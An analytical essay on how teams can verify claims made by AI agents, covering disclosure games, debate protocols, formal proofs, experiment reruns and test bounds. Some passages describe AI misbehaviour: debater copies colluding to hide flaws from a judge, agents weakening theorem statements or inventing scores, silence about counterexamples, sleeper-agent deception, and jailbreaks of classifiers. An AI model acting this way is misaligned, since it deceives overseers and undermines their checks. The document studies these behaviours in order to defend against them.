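Suppose the true quality is 2. The defender proves that it is "2 or 5", and the team raises its estimate to 3.5, whereas a skeptical team would have estimated 2. The refuter then proves "not a 5". This leaves only 2 and ends the exchange, because the defender cannot truthfully prove anything that would make 5 possible again.

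When the team's estimate is above the true grade, the refuter gains by proving the exact grade, and when it is below, the defender gains by doing so. Each agent can therefore guarantee itself the true grade, and neither can do better. This holds regardless of who speaks last or how badly the team interprets vague statements, as long as the team believes exact proofs.

A refuter also solves the problem with yes-or-no decisions, where a lone agent could get methods below the team's bar approved by staying vague. The refuter would prove it whenever a method was below the bar, so only methods that met the bar would pass.

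Milgrom and Roberts add that competition can also work when the receiver wants to advance the senders' welfare. Suppose a manager divides computing time among several teams and wants the largest total benefit. If the current division doesn't achieve this, a better division must leave at least one team better off, and that team has a reason to disclose the facts in its favour.

The agents discussed so far could prove any true statement. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study exchanges in which speakers can prove only some of what they know. The receiver needs surprisingly little proof if it knows that the speakers disagree about what it should do, since one of them will always have a reason to correct a mistaken inference.

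Suppose, for example, that no agent can prove what the quality is, but either can disprove any particular wrong grade. Under a simple rule, a named grade stands until an agent disproves it and names another. If the quality is 3 and the defender names 5, the refuter can disprove the 5 and name 1, the defender can disprove the 1 and name 4, and so on. The exchange ends when an agent names 3, because nobody can disprove it. An agent that would do better under the true grade than under the current wrong one can also disprove the wrong grade and name 3 at once. The team doesn't have to know which agent wants what, so one agent of each kind would also have solved the earlier case in which the team couldn't tell whether an agent wanted high or low reliance.

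### Where a rival doesn't help

Rivals may still share an interest in withholding the same information. Two agents that each defend their own method compete over whose method the team will use, but both lose if the team learns that the benchmark behind their scores is a poor measure of honesty. Each will expose the other's cherry-picked runs, but neither will mention the benchmark's weakness. Milgrom and Roberts find that outside the favourable cases, only competition together with sophisticated skepticism is enough.

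A rival also can't reveal evidence that nobody has. In the model where an agent has a record only half the time, a lone agent shows it in 29% of cases. If a refuter that also has a record half the time is added, the defender shows qualities above 0.5 and the refuter shows those below 0.5, each when it has a record, so the team learns the truth in 50% of cases. The figure is also 50% if both agents work from one log that exists half the time, and adding more agents that read the same log won't raise it. Likewise, if the available tests can't tell a 3 from a 5, a defender with a 3 can claim a 5 and no refuter can disprove it.

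Refuting a claim can also take more work than making it. Suppose a method's quality lies between 0 and 1, and the defender can claim any value at no cost. Only the refuter can prove the true quality, at a cost c, perhaps because it has to rerun the experiments. If the team believes any claim that nobody disputes, the refuter will speak up only when the team's error is larger than c. The defender therefore overstates the quality by c. If c is 0.3, the team will believe that a method worth 0.4 is worth 0.7.

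A shrewder team would ignore the defender and draw its conclusions from the refuter's silence. This reverses the earlier model of costly disclosure. The refuter proves the quality of every method below 1 − 2c and stays silent about the rest. If c is 0.3, the team learns the exact quality of methods below 0.4 and treats all the others as having quality 0.7.

Making a false claim can also take effort, if the evidence has to be doctored. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed senders with opposed interests who report to a receiver choosing between two options. Each sender can misreport at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. If lying had no cost, the reports would carry no information, and if it were impossible, both senders would tell the truth. In between, there are equilibria in which the receiver always chooses correctly, but these require the receiver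 to interpret certain unexpected reports as a sender deliberately harming itself. Under more sensible beliefs, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the receiver sometimes chooses wrongly.

When the two reports recommend different options, Vaccari's receiver can tell only that the truth is somewhere between them. If the senders are evenly matched, the receiver goes with the more extreme report. It matters that the receiver has only two options. Vaccari contrasts his result with an earlier model by Emons and Fluet, in which the receiver can respond with any number and can work out the truth even though both senders inflate their reports.

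### Cross-examination

A refuter with no evidence of its own may still attack the defender's evidence. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) ask when this helps. A plaintiff and a defendant each put effort into finding evidence, and an arbitrator then rules for one of them. In their numerical example, the two sides are equally likely to be in the right. With probability one half, the evidence is a single item that points the right way 70% of the time. Otherwise there is also a second item, which is conclusive. A plaintiff who finds a favourable first item and an unfavourable second one will show only the first, and this works unless the defendant has found the evidence too.

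Cross-examination tests whether the plaintiff is hiding something, but some honest plaintiffs fail. The cross-examiner wants failure to be as common as possible while still persuading the arbitrator, so it chooses questions that lump weak signs of concealment together with strong ones, until a plaintiff who fails is exactly as likely to be right as wrong. For a given body of evidence, the arbitrator then makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them favour the defendant.

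Both sides also put less effort into finding evidence, which makes matters worse. A defendant who can win by casting doubt has less reason to look, as does a plaintiff who may fail the test through bad luck. In the example, the defendant's chance of finding the evidence falls from 50% to 31%, and the plaintiff's from 86% to 79%.

The remedy is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's lawyer asks more questions after the cross-examination. Those questions separate the weak signs from the strong ones, so the cross-examiner gains nothing by lumping them together. Fluet and Lanzi worked through the example with two sets of possible tests, and the tests in the second set more often suggest concealment, whether or not there was any.

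| | No examination | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rulings, first set of tests | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Honest plaintiffs who fail | – | 44% | 5% |
| Concealing plaintiffs who fail | – | 85% | 55% |
| Correct rulings, second set of tests | 76.8% | 71.7% | 76.0% |
| Honest plaintiffs who fail | – | 65% | 19% |
| Concealing plaintiffs who fail | – | 99% | 65% |

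An arbitrator with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. In this model, adding redirect always improves on cross-examination alone. With the second set of tests, however, the arbitrator would still do slightly better without any questioning, because the plaintiff looks less hard for evidence when questioning is allowed. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a procedure should have either no examination, or cross-examination combined with redirect or a substitute for redirect, such as questioning by the court. By the same reasoning, a team that lets a refuter interrogate an agent should let the agent respond, or the team should question the agent itself. The team should also check that the refuter is still running experiments and not just raising doubts.

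### Debate as a protocol

Producing the second item in that example is enough to settle the case. But a claim about an AI system may rest on thousands of records, none of which is conclusive alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, a way for two AI systems to reduce such a claim to something a person can check.

A person asks a question and two AI systems each give an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In training, the winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, so their interests are exactly opposed. Irving and his co-authors conjectured that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

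Suppose the defender says 40 of a model's 1,024 test transcripts contain a lie, when the real number is 56. The judge doesn't have time to read them all. The refuter disputes the figure, and the rules then require the defender to split it. The defender says 18 of the first 512 transcripts contain a lie and 22 of the rest do, when the true numbers are 18 and 38. The two parts have to add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one part is false too. The refuter disputes the count for the second half, and the defender has to split that. After ten splits, a single transcript is left, which the defender has described wrongly, and the judge reads it.

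The defender wins the debate if the claim about that one transcript is true and loses if it is false, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. If the defender's figures are right at every step, the final claim will be true whichever half the refuter picks each time.

Irving and his co-authors described the gain using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They considered a judge whose amount of checking can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a single untrusted adviser, this judge can verify answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe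 PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Debate can help a judge check claims that a single adviser can't prove briefly. In a board game, for example, a proof that White wins from some position would have to cover every reply Black might make. In a debate, the opponent chooses the reply it thinks strongest, so the judge only has to follow one game to its end.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last step right. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the second assumption holds in alignment research. If the last step is to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one, experts may disagree, and the judge may be wrong. Splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far this holds for alignment. Debate also does not settle how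 to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the transcript example, the refuter knew the correct count for every half. Suppose instead that the refuter has read only a random sample, which shows that the total of 40 is too low. If the defender spreads the 16 missing lies evenly, each half looks only slightly off, and after a few splits the refuter can't tell which part is wrong. A transcript the refuter picks at random has a 1.6% chance of being one that the defender has misdescribed.

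Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the general problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false but unable to point to a false step. The judge can't simply reject every long argument whose steps nobody can refute, because some true claims also need long arguments. The problem is an extreme case of a false claim being harder to refute than to make.

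In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as an answer. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, as before. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of having to say which is false, and the prover then has to challenge those probabilities.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold. An estimator that suspects a flaw but can't locate it can give each step a 99% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are. These estimates give the whole argument about a 37% chance of being right, so the estimator has cast doubt on it without finding the flaw. If a dishonest prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no obvious step to challenge.

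The example also shows the limit of the method. If each step had a 99.9% chance, the whole argument would have a 90% chance, so the outcome depends on a difference too small for anyone to defend. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore assume stability, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. Using the protocol for a safety claim therefore requires a stable argument for that claim, and it isn't known how many true safety claims have one.

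### Whether debate helps judges

Irving and his co-authors first tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters, one of them honest, took turns choosing them.

Most later experiments use a reading task that resembles the disclosure models. Two debaters have read a long story that the judge has not, and they argue for different answers to a question about it. In the main versions, a program checks whether each quotation appears in the story, so debaters can select their evidence but can't invent it.

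In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for both sides did not help people answer hard questions of this kind. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate over several rounds, and human judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The comparison with unaided judges favors debate because they were guessing between two answers about a story they hadn't read, so Michael's comparison with a single adviser is fairer.

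In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of question, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of question. Compared with letting judges answer on their own, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on problems such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything. A rival is good at bringing out evidence that somebody holds. An alignment team often has all the logs but lacks the skill to interpret them, and these results are less encouraging for that situation.

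Also in 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. The judge, another language model, became about four percentage points more accurate. Training a single adviser to be persuasive brought no such gain, as one would expect if a persuasive model needs an opponent to stay truthful.

A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which they already had strong opinions. Those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate overall than those who heard from only one. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for skeptics, who had more to correct.

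In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether the judge had reached it. None involved a question to which nobody knows the answer, such as whether a new model is deceptive. The debaters were also far weaker than current systems.

### Two copies of one model

Debaters are often two copies of the same model. This helps because neither side can win just by being more capable, and both have the same knowledge. In their work on debate, Barnes and Christiano used this to let a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, without access to the later arguments. This makes it harder for the opponent to use a word in one sense and later switch to another.

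A copy is therefore a good defence against a debater that hides a flaw it knows about, but a poor one against a flaw the model doesn't notice. If a model overlooks one flaw in five, a rival that overlooks flaws at the same rate but independently would leave one in 25 undetected, while an exact copy with the same blind spots would still leave one in five. Bowkis and colleagues argue similarly that in AI research generally, agents that share weights, training data and training methods tend to make the same mistakes. Using a different model helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, in one large set of results, two language models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

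Copies may also share an interest. Training makes them compete by rewarding only one, but if the model has acquired a hidden aim, both copies have it. The refuter might then not report a flaw whose discovery would harm that aim, even though reporting it would win the debate. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise authorship from subtle clues, so a debater might detect that its opponent is a copy without being told. The judge would see an ordinary debate in which one side argued a little less well. A team can guard against this by planting known flaws and counting how many the refuter reports, although a refuter that recognises a planted flaw could report it and omit the real ones.

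## Formal proofs

A formal proof lets a computer check every step of the defender's argument, so the team does not need a refuter. Formal proofs come closer than anything else alignment researchers produce to the hard evidence in Grossman's and Milgrom's models.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, which most of the work described below uses, the author writes the theorem in Lean's language, followed by a series of commands such as "use induction" or "simplify both sides". Lean expands the commands into a complete argument. A small program called the kernel then rejects the argument unless every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

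The kernel works the same way whether an expert, a beginner or an AI system writes the commands. In Dewatripont and Tirole's example, a reader with only a minute could learn nothing from a thirty-page proof. With a Lean version, that reader can learn that the theorem holds without following the argument.

Making more attempts also doesn't help an agent formally prove a false theorem, because no valid formal proof of it exists. More attempts do help with prose proofs. Suppose a prose proof of a false claim has a 5% chance of convincing a reviewer. An agent that writes fifty independent drafts and can tell which is most convincing has a 92% chance of having one that passes.

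The reader still has to trust the kernel, the assumptions and the theorem's wording. The kernel is the smallest worry because it is short and independent versions exist that can recheck a proof. The assumptions need more care because authors can add their own axioms or mark a gap with a placeholder, and some commands pass calculations to Lean's compiler, a much larger program that the reader then also has to trust. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can find most of these assumptions quickly.

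A theorem's wording is harder to check than its proof, because checking it takes a person who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a familiar formula may not have its usual meaning. A theorem can also be vacuously true. For example, "Every model that meets these conditions is honest" is easy to prove if the conditions contradict each other.

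Experts make such mistakes regularly. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians wrote Lean versions of 50 theorems by hand and reviewed them. AI systems then audited them and found mistakes in 11. In seven more cases, the Lean version was faithful, but the published theorem was false because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. By October 2026, volunteers had merged 511 corrections into a public collection of 3,604 formal statements.

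Checking the wording of a formal statement is still far less work than checking its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which twelve formal statements covered the main claims of 249 pages of papers.

An agent that earns credit for any proof Lean accepts can keep rewording the theorem until it finds a version weak enough to prove. The team can prevent this by writing the formal statement itself before the agent starts and not letting the agent change it.

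### A certificate for a classifier

The wording of some machine learning theorems is easy to misread. Suppose a classifier gives each input a score, labels it "honest" if the score is above zero and "deceptive" otherwise, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs. If an input scores 3, any input less than 1.5 away scores more than 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. The classifier therefore labels every input within that distance "honest", including inputs nobody has tested.

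Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter obtained certificates of this kind for a large image classifier in 2019. For 49% of test images, the label was correct and provably stayed the same within a distance of 0.5. Their method estimates the classifier's response to random noise by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If an image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, all between 0 and 1, changing every value by 0.0012 keeps it within that distance. A change of 0.0012 is less than a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 exceeds the distance. The certificate therefore rules out a real kind of attack, in which someone alters an image imperceptibly, but rotating the picture slightly would usually take it outside the guarantee.

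Suppose the classifier is a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity, and an agent reports that the monitor is "provably robust". The theorem guarantees that activity within a certain distance of a given example gets the same label as the example. This holds at any distance for a monitor that labels everything "honest". The theorem doesn't guarantee that the label was right, that the model's activity in real use will be close to any certified example, or that activity labelled "honest" goes with honest intentions.

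### Proofs in ordinary prose

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, which leaves out steps that a competent reader can fill in. AI systems can write proofs of this kind that are wrong but persuasive. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, their own field, with one or two relevant papers for each. It produced nearly correct proofs for three, though for one of these it refuted their conjecture and proved a different bound. Its proofs for the other two were wrong but looked plausible and even convincing until Feldman and Karbasi examined them in detail. Checking took so long that they tested only one model on five problems.

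Later models are much stronger, but they still make mistakes that other models miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a specialised checker running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,000 times, so the rounds probably shared a blind spot.

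The same source reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. These cases illustrate what the checker can do, but they don't establish how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

Many errors in proofs can be repaired. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed 26 errors that an AI judge had found in AI-written proofs, and dismissed its complaints about two other propositions. The model repaired all 26 errors when the researchers told it what to avoid. A reader who finds an error in a proof therefore still doesn't know whether the theorem is false.

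A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the prose proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a short proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

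Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

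The mismatch between the paper's proof and the Lean proof does no harm if a reader only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use an intermediate step from the paper in other work, because Lean may never have checked that step. Alignment researchers will often want to reuse steps this way, to adapt a proof about one system to the next.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

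On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs came with Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

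A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and statements, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

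By the end of November, no public tally of independently confirmed results seemed to exist. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague had been unable to understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The most systematic outside study among these sources is Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searched 38 of the 372 groups for reusable ideas. Xie corrected some statements, hypotheses and counts, but did not certify the proofs.

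According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the ones the model failed to solve. The failures don't affect whether the theorems with faithful Lean proofs are true. They matter a great deal for judging the other results, because some wrong proofs will look right among thousands of attempts. They also matter for judging how capable the model is.

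In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logical problems, and released a Lean proof with the result. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis joined a group to examine the claim. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group stressed that its involvement did not certify the result. At the same time, OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, until a committee of five physicists was convinced of it. Until the committee publishes the proof, OpenAI's claim is cheap talk to everyone else because they cannot check it.

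Mathematicians want more from a proof than certification that the result is true. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted, restates the norm that authors should understand their arguments and have personally verified them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice.

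### Building safety on formal guarantees

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that the most promising alignment research to automate is the kind people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. AI systems could then use that research to help with the rest. Some researchers want to go further and make formal proof the basis for trusting an AI system.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed an approach with three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may be a probability, such as an upper limit on the yearly chance of an accident. Britain's Advanced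 Research and Invention Agency later funded similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme, in which a "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within the limits of such a guarantee.

Formal proofs are appealing partly because they cover every case the world model allows, whereas tests only sample a system's behaviour. A reader can also check a proof even when its author is far more capable and possibly hostile. The plan to automate alignment research leads to this situation, in which few other kinds of evidence remain reliable.

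Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems like the human body that nobody can describe in enough detail. Many harms are also hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for manipulating a person, for example, whereas a rule that a power grid must not exceed its rated voltage can be written as one.

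Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, as long as reality falls within that range, and developers can start with well-understood domains such as power grids. This works, but a wider range makes safety harder to prove. A grid controller that keeps 10% of its capacity in reserve is provably safe if the model allows demand to jump by at most 5%. If the model cautiously allows a 20% jump, the proof fails and the gatekeeper blocks the controller, even though it may be safe in practice.

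A proof also cannot reduce the chance that the world model is wrong. If the proof limits the risk of harm to one in a million within the model, but the team thinks there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the team can only conclude that the overall risk is at most about 1%. The evidence for the world model comes from observation and expert judgement, which are harder to check than a proof.

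The objection about scale is weakening. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as specified. Proving its roughly 8,700 lines of code correct took some 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years. Large AI models have billions of parameters and no comparable specification. But AI systems now write proofs cheaply, and by October 2026 one system had formally proved 40 of the 50 theorems in the *Annals* dataset. Supporters also point out that verifying a gatekeeper, or the actions it approves, may be enough without proving anything about the model's internals.

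Narrow formal guarantees look more attainable than a proof that an AI system is safe. For example, a team could ask for a proof that its logging software records every run and that an agent cannot alter the entries. The proof would assume that the hardware works and that nobody bypasses the software, but it would give skeptical readers more reason to trust that the record is complete.

### When there is no proof

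A skeptical reader who assumes the worst when a proof is missing will usually be wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five leading models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures, with a $300 budget per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. Astra's other 66 attempts ran out of money without a verified answer, which is almost no evidence about whether those conjectures are true.

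Finding a proof also depends on how much someone pays for the search. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a model settled 147 of 492 conjectures about number sequences at $50 each, and estimates that $200 each would settle about 216. It found no clear limit to the gains from spending more.

Suppose the team thinks a safety claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that an agent can prove such a claim 3% of the time if it is true. If the agent fails to find a proof, the team should lower its estimate only to 49%. The estimate would fall to 41% if the agent could prove true claims 30% of the time, and to 9% if it could prove them 90% of the time. Failure is therefore much evidence against a claim only if the claim would be easy to prove if true, such as the claim that a short program never deletes a file.

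In Dye's model, agents with bad results could pass for agents with nothing to show, and the same can happen with formal proofs. An agent that has found a counterexample to its own safety claim can say nothing and look like one that ran out of budget. A team can remove the incentive to stay silent by giving as much credit for a disproof as for a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* scores its conjectures this way, and one of Astra's two successes was a counterexample.

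## What rerunning an experiment confirms

Most claims in alignment research are about how trained models behave, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. A reader can rerun an experiment, much as Lean can recheck a proof, but a successful rerun establishes far less than a successful proof check does.

Suppose an agent reports that its training method raised a model's score on an honesty test from 60% to 75%, and concludes that the method makes models more honest. The conclusion depends on five separate claims.

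| Claim | How it could be false | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obtained these scores | It invented a score or misread its own output | The original logs, or a rerun |
| Others can obtain them again | The agent had a lucky run, or left out a step | A rerun with fresh randomness |
| The method caused the gain | The two models also differed in some other way | A comparison in which only the method differs |
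| The gain holds on new data | The method fits this particular test or model | Tests and models the agent never used |
| The test tracks honesty | The model learned what the test rewards | Evidence from outside the test |

Rerunning the agent's code checks only the first two claims. If the rerun uses the same random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, it may just reproduce a result the agent got by luck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes confirming a result by rerunning the analysis on shared data and code from testing the same question on new data.

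A rerun adds more confidence when the doubt is about the claims it checks. Suppose the team is 98% sure of the first claim and, assuming the earlier claims are true, 95%, 85%, 70% and 50% sure of the next four. It should then be 28% sure of the whole conclusion. A successful rerun settles the first two claims, which raises this to only 30%. If the agent often made up its results, and the team was 60% sure of the first two claims together, the same rerun would raise its confidence in the conclusion from 18% to 30%.

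Rerunning the same software would not have revealed the main problems described in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark tested AI models that interpret medical images, and one headline finding was that "System B" reduced hallucinations. The audit withdrew this finding because the score measured disagreement with labels from written reports, and nobody had checked the models' answers against the images. It also withdrew a comparison of two set-ups for Claude because the software had sent Claude the same prompt in both.

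### What a rerun costs and who can do it

Experiments on small models take little compute to rerun. Chen and colleagues gave each method about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. Retraining the ten winning models would take about five hours on such a chip, and retraining all 1,601 methods would take about 800, not counting testing. They have also published their code and benchmarks.

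Many researchers don't publish their code. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide for AI agents taking part in a project to reproduce the major claims of every paper at a large machine learning conference, and it gives this as a reason for the project. In 2026, even the reproducibility track at NeurIPS, another such conference, only "strongly recommended" that authors share their code.

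Agents can do much of the work, but someone then has to check the agents. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, uses an automated auditor to grade each attempt. Its rubric gives no credit for a number the agent printed without a record of running the experiment. The benchmark leaves out papers with missing materials, so it can't show how agents would do on the papers that are hardest to check.

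For a commercial model, the reader may not be able to test the same system. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets three conditions for linking a developer's safety evaluation to the model it now serves. The evaluation must name the exact version tested, outside users must still have access to that version, and the document must give enough detail for others to repeat the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that if research grants don't pay for access to current models, a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry may do most of the informative evaluations, while independent groups test older models that are free to use.

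### One working attack, or 300 clean tests

A rerun is most conclusive when the claim is that something exists. If an agent reports a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the team can enter the prompt and see whether it works. One success proves the flaw exists, even if earlier attempts failed. The team also doesn't have to ask whether a test score is a good proxy for the behaviour, because it has seen the behaviour itself.

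A claim confirmed by rerunning an experiment can still be narrower than it sounds. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that models trained to be secretly malicious stayed deceptive after safety training. This shows that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not how often ordinary training produces it. A 2026 post reports that Anthropic's auditing methods can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. Safety would require the audits to catch every saboteur, including those that hide.

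No number of tests can prove that a model never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 tests without a failure rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. They don't rule out 0.5%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 tests 22% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. At that confidence level, n tests without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

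Even this bound assumes a good set of tests. If the 300 tests are ten rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the model responds to all ten the same way, the team has in effect run 30 tests and can only rule out failure rates above about 10%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain phrase will pass any number of tests that don't include it.

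Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the untested cases. Anthropic reports that experts spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which guard against prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and none found a universal jailbreak. If experts find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, this result rules out a rate above about one per thousand hours. A more skilled attacker might find them faster, and a large group of AI agents could put in a thousand hours in an afternoon.

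A record of tests with no failures lets an agent prove an upper limit on the failure rate for similar cases. A skeptical team will assume a failure rate of 1% after 300 clean tests, so an agent with a much safer method has a reason to run 3,000. This is unraveling again, and it continues until further tests aren't worth running.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on a problem chosen because agents' progress on it was easy to score. In this problem, a small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels. The small model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

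The score is the "performance gap recovered". It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the model does as well as it would after training on the correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would give 80% accuracy, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, calls this task "crisp" because its outcome can be verified, and contrasts it with the "fuzzier" problems common in alignment research. Experts can check whether a crisp task succeeded and agree on the answer, whereas fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success.

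Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, where the task is to predict which of two replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The two researchers would have had 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day, and they were adjusting known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what spending that much on agents can achieve than of whether agents or people are better researchers.

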